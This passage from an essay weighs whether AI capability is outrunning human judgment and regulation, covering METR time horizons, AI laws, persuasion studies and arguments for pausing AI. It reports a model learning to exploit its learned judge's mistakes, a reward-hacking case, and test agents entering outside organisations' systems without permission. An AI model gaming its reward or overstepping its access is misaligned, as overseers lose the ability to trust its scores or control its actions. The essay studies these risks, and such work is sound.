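
Where no automatic check exists, developers can train a second model to predict how people would score an answer, and use its scores instead. The Habermas Machine used such a model to predict each member's ranking. A learned judge can score millions of answers, but its mistakes can be exploited. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large model as the true judge and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then trained a language model to score well with the imitators. Its score from the large model rose at first, then fell as it learned to exploit the imitators' mistakes. The fall came later when the imitators were larger and trained on more data. A model trained to judge wisdom would have the same weakness, and there would be no true score to reveal it.

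In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a flaw is easier to spot when an opponent points it out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found a clear benefit when the debaters knew something the judge did not, but mixed results on other kinds of task.

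Debate therefore works well for passing on information. It is less clear that debate settles questions about aims, where the two sides may know all the same facts. Dai has described philosophy as a debate that may never end, because someone can always produce a new argument that overturns the last. A judge who stops the debate after ten rounds does not know whether an eleventh would have changed the verdict.

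Developers can also train forecasting systems on real outcomes, either by waiting for events to happen or by using past events whose outcomes were not in the model's training data. Airlines have learned a great deal from near misses and small accidents, which are more common than disasters. But a policy's effects take time to appear. If change came ten times faster, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines, a law that took ten years to show its effects would do so after a century's worth of change, and the results might no longer apply.

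Another reply is that bad judgment is less often about hard questions than the objection implies. Often people lack a fact that somebody else has. Kennedy did not know about the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, and Americans who feared a missile gap in 1960 were wrong about the numbers. Facts like these can be checked, so AI could help supply them without being wise, and better forecasts and treaty inspection would reduce such errors. This seems to be the strongest reason for optimism, but institutions may not use better information even if AI can provide it. The officials who allowed leaded petrol back on sale in 1926 had already heard the warnings.

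### Judgment about aims

More information improves the choice of aims less than it improves any other part of wisdom. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons to think that AI could help even with this. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so AI could do it quickly. Superintelligent systems could devise ways to produce a good AI philosopher. People already know some things about philosophy, so an AI could copy whatever makes that possible.

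The first reason also applies to mathematics, but mathematicians can check their answers with proofs. The second holds only if the systems could recognise a good philosopher they had produced. The third is the most persuasive, because it requires only that AI do what people already do. Forethought describes a future in which developers build better versions of today's models, and these make competent philosophical decisions without answering every question. Such a model might be a more reflective adviser than most governments have now.

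People disagree, however, about what counts as competent philosophy. Philosophers in the English-speaking analytic and continental European traditions often regard each other's work as confused, and each group would want AI to reason its way. Some people doubt that there is one correct method. If they are right, a society that hands philosophical questions to AI before agreeing on how to approach them will have chosen a method without noticing.

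Johnson and colleagues would give AI good ways of reasoning instead of a fixed list of values, because training it on today's values could stall moral progress. They leave open whether AI could become wiser than people and how people would know if it had. One conceivable test is to train a model only on texts from before 1600, when educated Europeans regarded slavery as natural, and see whether it comes to reject slavery. Success would be impressive, but researchers would be judging the model by what people believe now. A model that had reached a moral insight people still lack would fail the same kind of test.

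## Is AI widening the gap so far?

AI's eventual effect on human judgment is uncertain, but records since 2024 already show how fast AI systems have gained abilities and when governments have imposed binding duties on the companies that build them. Comparing the two can't give a single number for the gap, but it shows how much the systems changed while each rule was pending.

### Capability since 2024

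METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model has a given chance of success, usually 50 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR times skilled professionals on a set of mostly software tasks. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the time people took. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success.

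GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a time horizon of five or six minutes on METR's January 2026 task set. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released eighteen months later, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since the start of 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019.

These figures depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 that January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mainly because of the new tasks. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest.

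*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more reliable than any single point on it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so a model can cross that range with little real improvement. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed much of the easy range in 2024, so some of that year's rapid growth was probably an artefact, but the growth since then is harder to explain that way.

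By early 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for METR's chart to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the number literally. In May METR added a notice to its chart that values above 16 hours were unreliable, and it did not publish an update with longer, more open-ended tasks until 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. For half a year, the most closely watched measure of AI's power could not reliably measure the most powerful models. This is a small but direct case of judgment falling behind power, because it is hard to govern an ability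 that people cannot measure.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, Epoch puts the pace at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points go with one doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, so the two measures roughly agree. But both rely mostly on tests that a computer can score, so they could miss the same things.

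Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so one more point on a benchmark may be a trivial gain or an enormous one. If he is right, exponential improvement on a measure may not mean that the ability itself is improving exponentially. Still, a model that finishes a five-hour programming task can do something that a model limited to five-minute tasks cannot, however ability is measured.

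In November METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks that four of its researchers spent at the company. The main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively credits about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Some of Anthropic's speed may therefore have come from catching up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's warnings, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress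 from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR's update of 20 November included some tasks whose results are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the objection that AI learns slowly where nobody can check the answer. The blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about an OpenAI model of November 2026 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He says it has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom" because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. That is one reviewer's impression, and METR's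 results are better evidence.

### When the duties bind

The first laws aimed at the makers of the most capable AI systems have taken effect since 2024, and several others have dates.

| Rule | When it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Documentation, and for the most powerful models, assessing and reducing serious risks |
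| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | January 2026 | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Risk management and human oversight |
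| EU AI Act, AI inside regulated products | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | The same duties |
| Illinois law | From 2028 | Audits of AI developers |

AI changed while the European Union was still drafting its AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them in negotiations after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk uses by sixteen months and those for products by a year.

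In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described US audit requirements as slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress. Until those requirements are in place, evaluators such as METR get whatever access each company chooses to give. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

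The control lag for AI depends on which date is taken as the point when people recognised the danger. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply 26 months after the statement, and the Commission could enforce them 38 months after it. Both lags are much shorter than the 13 years for CFCs or the 18 for nuclear tests. But the lag is 65 years if it is counted from 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might give machines purposes they did not really want.

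Measuring the delay in years also fails to show how much the technology changed during it. GPT-4, released two months before the 2023 statement, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. By August 2025, when the EU's duties began to apply, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes, about six doublings longer. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly eight doublings past GPT-4. If horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow sixteenfold during the sixteen-month postponement of the high-risk duties.

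By the same count, however, the yield of the most powerful nuclear bomb doubled nearly twelve times between Hiroshima and the test ban. AI is not obviously the worse case, though explosive force and task length are very different measures.

The timetable also leaves out many existing controls on AI. Ordinary laws on fraud, negligence and computer crime cover much of what people do with it. China has regulated public generative AI services since August 2023, although its rules mainly concern content. Companies also restrict their own systems, and some paused parts of their work in 2026.

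However, a date shows only when a duty starts, and a regulator may enforce that duty weakly or not at all. No rule in the table limits how capable a model may become, just as the 1963 test ban did not limit nuclear arsenals. In 2026, AI agents being tested at leading companies entered outside organisations' systems without permission, so the companies' own controls had gaps too.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a human reviewer controls a system only with usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene, and a way to change the outcome. METR's visit to Anthropic shows how hard the evidence is to share. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so outsiders largely have to trust METR's reading of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the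 causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, publishing some of the information the public needs to judge the danger would also increase it. A regulator with legal powers of inspection could see such evidence without publishing it, as bank examiners do.

### Why the gap could keep widening

Customers pay for capability sooner than they pay for judgment. Someone who buys a coding model can tell the same day whether its programs run, but a ministry that buys strategic advice may not know for years whether it was good. Suppose better coding would earn a company $100 million now, while better advice would earn $150 million in five years, once customers had seen whose advice worked. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the $150 million is worth about $93 million today. The company would improve the coding first, even if its managers cared about both and the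 advice would eventually earn more.

Commercial pressure can also favor safety, since few businesses want an agent that deletes their files. After the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI put more people on the problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, though much of that increase came after the break-in.

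#### Persuasion and deliberation

A company can also measure persuasion far more easily than good deliberation. A persuader learns within minutes whether a listener changed their mind or gave money, and developers can train a model on that result. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI out-persuaded the debaters and was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations.

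An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, shows where such an advantage comes from. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in experiments that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and telling it how to argue added up to 27 percent. Personalising the message or using a larger model mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

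If this pattern holds, a campaign that wants votes has a reason to buy the less truthful model. There are no comparable results for deliberation, where the best-known evidence is still the Habermas Machine's modest gain in agreement.

Persuasion can also correct errors. In a 2024 experiment by the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues, about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a language model that argued against it with evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But people in such studies have agreed to a conversation, which most voters would not do with a political chatbot, so the experiments don't measure how many people would listen outside a study.

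#### Institutions that stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people. Employers need workers, who can quit. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep enough of them content. If AI systems can do the work, buy the goods and staff the offices, this dependence weakens, and so does people's power to correct institutions that treat them badly.

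Workers would lose bargaining power if machines produced most of a country's income. If workers produce 60 percent of the income, a strike by half of them stops about 30 percent of it. If machines reduce the workers' share to 10 percent, the same strike stops about 5 percent, and a government could wait for it to end.

This could happen without anyone seizing power. Each firm that replaces staff, and each ministry that automates a department, may be acting sensibly. Kulveit and colleagues add that the systems reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can lobby the state, and the state can shape the culture in which people might have objected. Collective judgment would decline because people's views would count for less, even though individuals would be no less wise. In the worst case, people would lose their influence permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe.

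The argument is theoretical and depends on AI that can replace people in nearly every role. There is little evidence that this is starting. In the OpenAI report, the median respondent among research staff said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep advanced coding agents for three months. But the question was hypothetical, and OpenAI says that humans remain central to the work. Institutions could also choose to keep depending on people. For example, a country can require human judges or voters even if machines would be quicker.

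#### Advice for those who hold it

Better advice might widen the gap if only a few people receive it. Anthropic's fastest progress in 2026 came from models it had not released, according to The Indian Express, so its staff had better assistants than any legislature could buy. Price also limits access. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year. Few parliaments could spend that much on each official who oversees AI companies.

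Ordinary models are much cheaper. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by thezvi, pointed out that for $20 a month anyone can now use a model that surpasses the best human intelligence in some domains. An official with such a model may be far better informed than one without it, even if the company she regulates has a stronger one. Whether that inequality matters depends on the task. A good model is enough to check a tax calculation, but in a treaty negotiation it matters which side has the better model.

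#### A century in a decade

All these effects would be worse if AI sped up technology in general. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a century's discoveries arriving in ten years while human institutions keep their usual pace. They think something like this could happen. They estimate that the total thinking AI systems do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total people do. Once AI can do a human researcher's work, the effective number of researchers would grow at roughly the AI rate.

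If change came ten times faster than normal, forty years of it would fall between one American presidential election and the next. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days, would have to end in about 31 hours, and one of Khrushchev's messages alone took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in readable form. The EU took more than five years to get from proposing its AI law to enforcing the first part of it against general-purpose models. At ten times the speed, more than fifty years of technical change would happen in that time.

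METR found about a doubling on well-defined tasks at one company, Anthropic, which is far from a tenfold increase across all the sciences. A tenfold increase would also need laboratories and factories to keep up. METR wrote that it saw no significant obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the visit.

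MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that technology accelerates while institutions stay slow. But slow institutions may also slow technology, because most inventions have to pass through companies, hospitals, courts and regulators before they change anything.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet, and to spread about as gradually. In later essays they stress that "normal" does not mean trivial, predictable or harmless.

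Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and people and organisations reorganising their work around those products. AI laboratories can greatly speed up invention without doing much to speed up the reorganisation. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors when they only replaced steam engines with them. To gain more, they had to redesign their buildings, train workers and organise production differently, which took about forty years.

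AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes can kill, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should. They cite a sepsis-detection program, adopted by many American hospitals, that missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. A benchmark would not have caught this, because benchmarks test answers to well-posed questions, while hospitals have incomplete records and overworked staff. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about law, where passing the bar exam does not show that a model can look after a client.

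They also hold that the thing to worry about is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. In their view, people have gained power over the centuries through tools, and AI is another tool, so people who use it also become better able to oversee AI. They find it implausible that anyone would give a system control over something important before it had proved reliable in less important work. They think careless companies tend to suffer for it, as several makers of self-driving cars did after accidents while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

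The possibility that AI will spread slowly is a strong objection to the argument that power outpaces wisdom. However well an AI system scores on benchmarks, it gives nobody power until someone uses it. If AI spreads slowly, power grows slowly, and institutions have decades to learn.

### The test of diffusion

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American firms whether they have recently used AI. About 18 percent said yes in November 2025 and about 22 percent in July 2026. At that pace, six percentage points a year, half of firms would use AI by early 2031. Adoption often speeds up before it slows down, and if the odds that a firm uses AI keep rising at the same rate, half would use it by late 2029. Either way, AI looks to be spreading like an ordinary technology. At its usual pace, METR's horizon would have doubled twice during the same eight months.

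But the survey is a crude measure of power because it counts a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails the same as a bank that has automated its lending. The share of firms using AI could therefore rise slowly while the leading firms change a great deal, or it could overstate how much firms rely on AI.

Evidence from real tasks also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Naam, a technology writer, used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that their agents complete 80 percent of the time in actual work. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and Naam finds the difference growing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work. None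 met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

OpenAI's report uses a different standard and shows faster improvement. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 percent. Both results can be true, because an agent may soon succeed at half of all long tasks while still failing too often at short ones to work without a supervisor. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it was.

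Some kinds of power hardly depend on wide adoption by firms, though. A persuasive model reaches people through phones they already own. One team with a dangerous pathogen could do immense harm even if few firms had adopted the methods it used. Adoption has also been very quick inside AI companies. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents rose by 62 percent in value between September and October alone. So slow adoption by the average firm mainly protects society from dangers that depend on such firms using AI, such as sudden mass unemployment or badly automated hospitals.

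Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation experiment counts somewhat against their prediction about persuasion, although giving to a good cause is not plainly against anyone's interests. The Metaculus cup that an AI won in 2026 counts against their prediction about forecasting, but the strongest human teams may still do better.

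If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, the gap may widen slowly, but the uses of AI that could help narrow it would also be delayed. A government that needs fifteen years to adopt a diagnostic program will probably not adopt a forecasting system or an AI treaty inspector much sooner.

### What would favour each side

Capability measures leave little doubt that AI's ability to do checkable work has grown faster since 2024 than binding rules on AI. It is uncertain whether people's power has grown that fast, but the next two years should produce evidence.

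If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the share of American firms using AI should be about 30 to 33 percent at the end of 2027. A share above 40 percent would be hard to reconcile with gradual diffusion, especially if firms had also handed whole departments over to AI. Naam's comparison suggests a second test, based on the length of real tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. If that length starts doubling every few months, as it does on benchmarks, the benchmarks will have shown the improvement before it reached real work. If it stays under an hour, the benchmarks will have been misleading.

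Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, Mother Jones reports. Speedups of at least two times at several companies, after accounting for their spending on computing, would support his forecast. So would a finding in METR's next update that models design useful tests, because it would mean the gains had spread to work that nobody can score automatically.

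Financial market prices may also help answer this question. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer such indicators to the opinions of people in the industry. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone, because in both cases people have less reason to save. High share prices for AI companies are less informative, because investors would also pay them if AI were a very profitable normal technology.

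Evidence about control is easier to collect. The EU's duties for high-risk AI may take effect in December 2027 or be delayed again, and in 2028 Illinois may receive real audits or reports that companies wrote themselves. If regulators fine a developer, or delay a dangerous use until the developer has shown it to be safe, institutions will have begun to control how fast AI spreads, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A serious accident with a system that an existing rule covered but nobody had inspected would suggest the opposite.

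## Should societies slow technology, speed up judgment, or do both?

When a technology demands more judgment than people have, they can slow the technology, improve their judgment, or attempt both. In 2020 Ord told the Future of Life Institute that it is "extremely difficult in practice" for humanity to go slow on technology, and that he did not recommend trying. Besides the problem of rivals, he had a tactical reason. Few people worked on existential risk at the time, and he thought that arguing against progress would waste their energy and probably "annoy and alienate" their audience. He wanted them to work on wisdom instead.

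### How Ord's position changed

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord considers a burst of progress that brings everything forward by a year, including science, the economy and moral norms. Whether this helps depends on what will eventually end humanity. Suppose the quality of life is 1 in the first year, rises by 1 each year, and reaches 10 in the tenth and last year, for a total of 55. If the end has a fixed date, as with an asteroid, the burst means people live through levels 2 to 11, for a total of 65. If an invention causes the end, it also arrives a year sooner, so people miss level 1 without reaching level 11, and the total falls to 54.

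Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. But if speeding everything up turned out to be bad, he sees a case for favouring moral and institutional progress and "perhaps even for delaying technological, economic, and scientific progress". Four years earlier, he had advised against even trying to delay technology.

By 2025 Ord wanted people to discuss a moratorium on AI beyond human level, which he suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. He cited human cloning and genetic changes that children would inherit as precedents. In both cases, scientists who were close to having the ability found that many of them were privately uneasy about it. They discussed it openly and set the technology aside, leaving later scientists free to reopen the question. Ord guessed that a moratorium on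 AI would have a 5 to 10 percent chance of working, which he thought was too high to give up on without a public conversation. By July 2026 he was also arguing that a moratorium is better than a pause, because a pause implies that work will resume automatically, whereas somebody has to make the case for lifting a moratorium.

In 2020 Ord was talking about technology in general, so his newer view of AI is not quite a reversal. But his worry about rivals applies to AI as much as to anything else, and his answer to it has changed. He now doubts that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma over advanced AI, because he thinks the risk makes building it a bad choice for either of them. In the two-country game, building became a bad choice once each builder's chance of causing a catastrophe exceeded 7.5 percent. Ord's view therefore depends on how large the danger is. A government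 that puts it at 2 percent will still want to race, and needs either better evidence or a binding agreement.

### Changing the order of inventions

People can also leave the overall pace alone and change which inventions come first, which Bostrom called differential technological development. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues built on this idea by advising governments and research funders to speed up technologies that reduce a specific risk and delay or stop those that increase it. Their example is climate policy, in which governments have helped low-emission energy develop sooner than it otherwise would have.

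In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg starts with the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to discourage wars of conquest by teaching cities how to withstand a siege. He divides protective inventions into three groups. Safety technologies change the dangerous thing itself, like the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its cause, and his example is the seat belt. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, such as solar panels in place of coal. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20 percent each time total shipments have doubled, and at that rate ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 percent.

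Sandberg prefers speeding up protection partly because bans often fail. Canada banned margarine for decades, largely because of lobbying by dairy farmers, but eventually gave up. In the 1990s the US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but code crosses borders too easily. He concludes from such cases that a ban can work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, if few people want it, or if one body can decide on the ban and enforce it. A ban tends to fail if people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, if the incentives are strong, or if many parties have to agree.

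By these criteria the most advanced AI is a mixed case. Training it requires data centres that inspectors could find, but demand is enormous and many companies and governments would have to cooperate. Once trained, a model is a file that others can copy. The criteria also weaken Ord's precedent, the restrictions on human cloning, since Sandberg thinks they held simply because hardly anyone wanted cloning. Ord grants that the incentive to break a moratorium on AI would be larger.

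Protective work needs less agreement than a ban does. Among ten countries that might build a dangerous technology, at least one probably will, just as at least one of ten hesitant funders will probably pay for a good vaccine. The order of inventions can also matter a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to begin long sea voyages before they invented vaccines, and the opposite order could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. Cryptographers are now trying to put the defense first by replacing today's encryption before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break it.

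Societies can't easily know in advance which inventions will protect people. When Hiram Maxim was asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated his book and drew on it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks danger is easier to foresee when it follows from a defining feature of the technology. For example, physicists knew long before 1945 that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones.

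Foresight is hardest for general-purpose technologies such as AI, which have many indirect effects. A program that finds flaws in software helps a bank's engineers fix them and a thief exploit them. Safety research can have the same double effect. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method of training AI on human feedback partly to make systems do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. Sandbrink and colleagues accept that their approach works only where people can foresee effects and change the timing, and find that both are sometimes possible.

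Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, adds a condition about who ends up with the power. Fortune (2023) describes his essay "My techno-optimism" as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his position d/acc, short for defensive, decentralised and democratic acceleration. He explains it again in *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (2025), the Chinese translation of a review he wrote a year later. He argues that people should speed up technologies that help them defend themselves more than they help them do harm, and favour those that spread power over those that let a small elite decide for everyone. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, and Community Notes, a system that lets users of the social network X add corrections to one another's posts.

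Buterin's approach is an alternative to Bostrom's surveillance state. Filtered air protects people from a virus whoever released it, without anyone having to watch the population. But refitting a country's buildings takes many years, and filtered air doesn't protect against missiles. Buterin acknowledges the problem of time, and Bitcoinist quotes him as saying, "we can't just accelerate the good, we also have to slow down the bad". He wants the law to hold people liable for harm that AI causes. If that is not enough, he would have governments prepare a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to give people time to get ready.

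### What a pause buys

The invented hazard formula sets the danger per decade at 1 percent times power divided by wisdom, which allows a rough comparison of these responses. Without any response, power doubles every ten years and wisdom every thirty. The table shows the results after five decades.

| Response | Power | Wisdom | Power ÷ wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 3.2 | 10.1 |
| Halt both power and wisdom for ten years | 16 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
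| Halt power for ten years while wisdom grows | 16 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Double wisdom's growth rate for ten years | 32 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Double wisdom's growth rate for all fifty years | 32 | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| Halve power's growth rate for all fifty years | 5.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Halve power's growth rate and double wisdom's for all fifty years | 5.7 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

If wisdom stops growing during the halt, the halt only delays the rise in the ratio by ten years. The ratio stays at 6.3 for that decade, then reaches 10.1 ten years later. People gain time but also live through an extra dangerous decade. Halting at the level of power reached in decade five, where the hazard is about 10 percent, would lower their chance of getting through that level from 77 percent to 69 percent.

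If wisdom keeps growing, halting the growth of power for ten years delays every later value of the ratio between power and wisdom by fifteen years. Ten of those years are just the length of the halt, and the other five come from wisdom growing by about a quarter during it. A pause therefore has a lasting benefit only to the extent that judgment improves while it lasts.

Doubling the growth rate of wisdom for fifty years appears to work better than a ten-year halt, leaving a ratio of power to wisdom of 3.2 rather than 5.0, but only because it lasts five times as long. If both last ten years, the halt does better. Slowing power for fifty years also does better than doubling wisdom's growth rate, because power grows three times as fast as wisdom and there is more growth to remove. In nearly every row, the ratio keeps rising after the fifth decade, and it falls only in the last row, where people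 do both. The table leaves out the drawbacks of each response, and nobody knows how to double the growth rate of wisdom. The formula also overstates the benefit of a halt that stopped vaccines.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a more formal reason for going slowly. It models a regulator who does not know whether a new technology is harmful and learns by watching people use it. In an extended version, people can also make a harmful technology safe by building institutions or inventing safeguards, but this gets harder as use spreads. For example, if the chance of fixing the problem is 20 percent a year while use is small and 5 percent a year once it is widespread, the chance of fixing it within five years is 67 percent in the first case and 23 percent in the second. The best policy in the model is a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, rather than a pause with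 a fixed end date.

Slower change does not guarantee better control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the gap between capability and control does not always widen when AI systems change faster than regulators respond, because the changes may be small or the safety margins large. By the same reasoning, a slowdown that gives reviewers enough time does not narrow the gap if their reviews are poor.

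McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimates how delaying superintelligence would change existential risk. If superintelligence had arrived in 2022, he thinks, the chance of an existential catastrophe would have been about 50 percent, and each year of AI safety research might lower it by one percentage point. Delay also adds some risk, because humanity would go longer without the protection a safe superintelligence could provide against other dangers. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in ten from AI and one in six in total, which leaves roughly 7 percent from other risks, or 0.07 percent a year. On these numbers, a year's delay removes about fifteen times as much risk as it adds.

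McAleese's one point a year is a guess, but it would have to be about fifteen times too high to reverse the result. The calculation assumes that safety researchers keep working during the delay. If they stopped too, the delay would only add risk. He also expects their work to become more useful as superintelligence gets closer and they can study systems more like it, which suggests that a year's delay would help more late than early.

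### The case against slowing

Delaying a technology that would save lives means more people die in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points would prevent the same number of expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. The delay is easily worth it if McAleese's guess is right, even leaving out future generations, but not if a year of safety research lowers the risk by only 0.01 percentage points.

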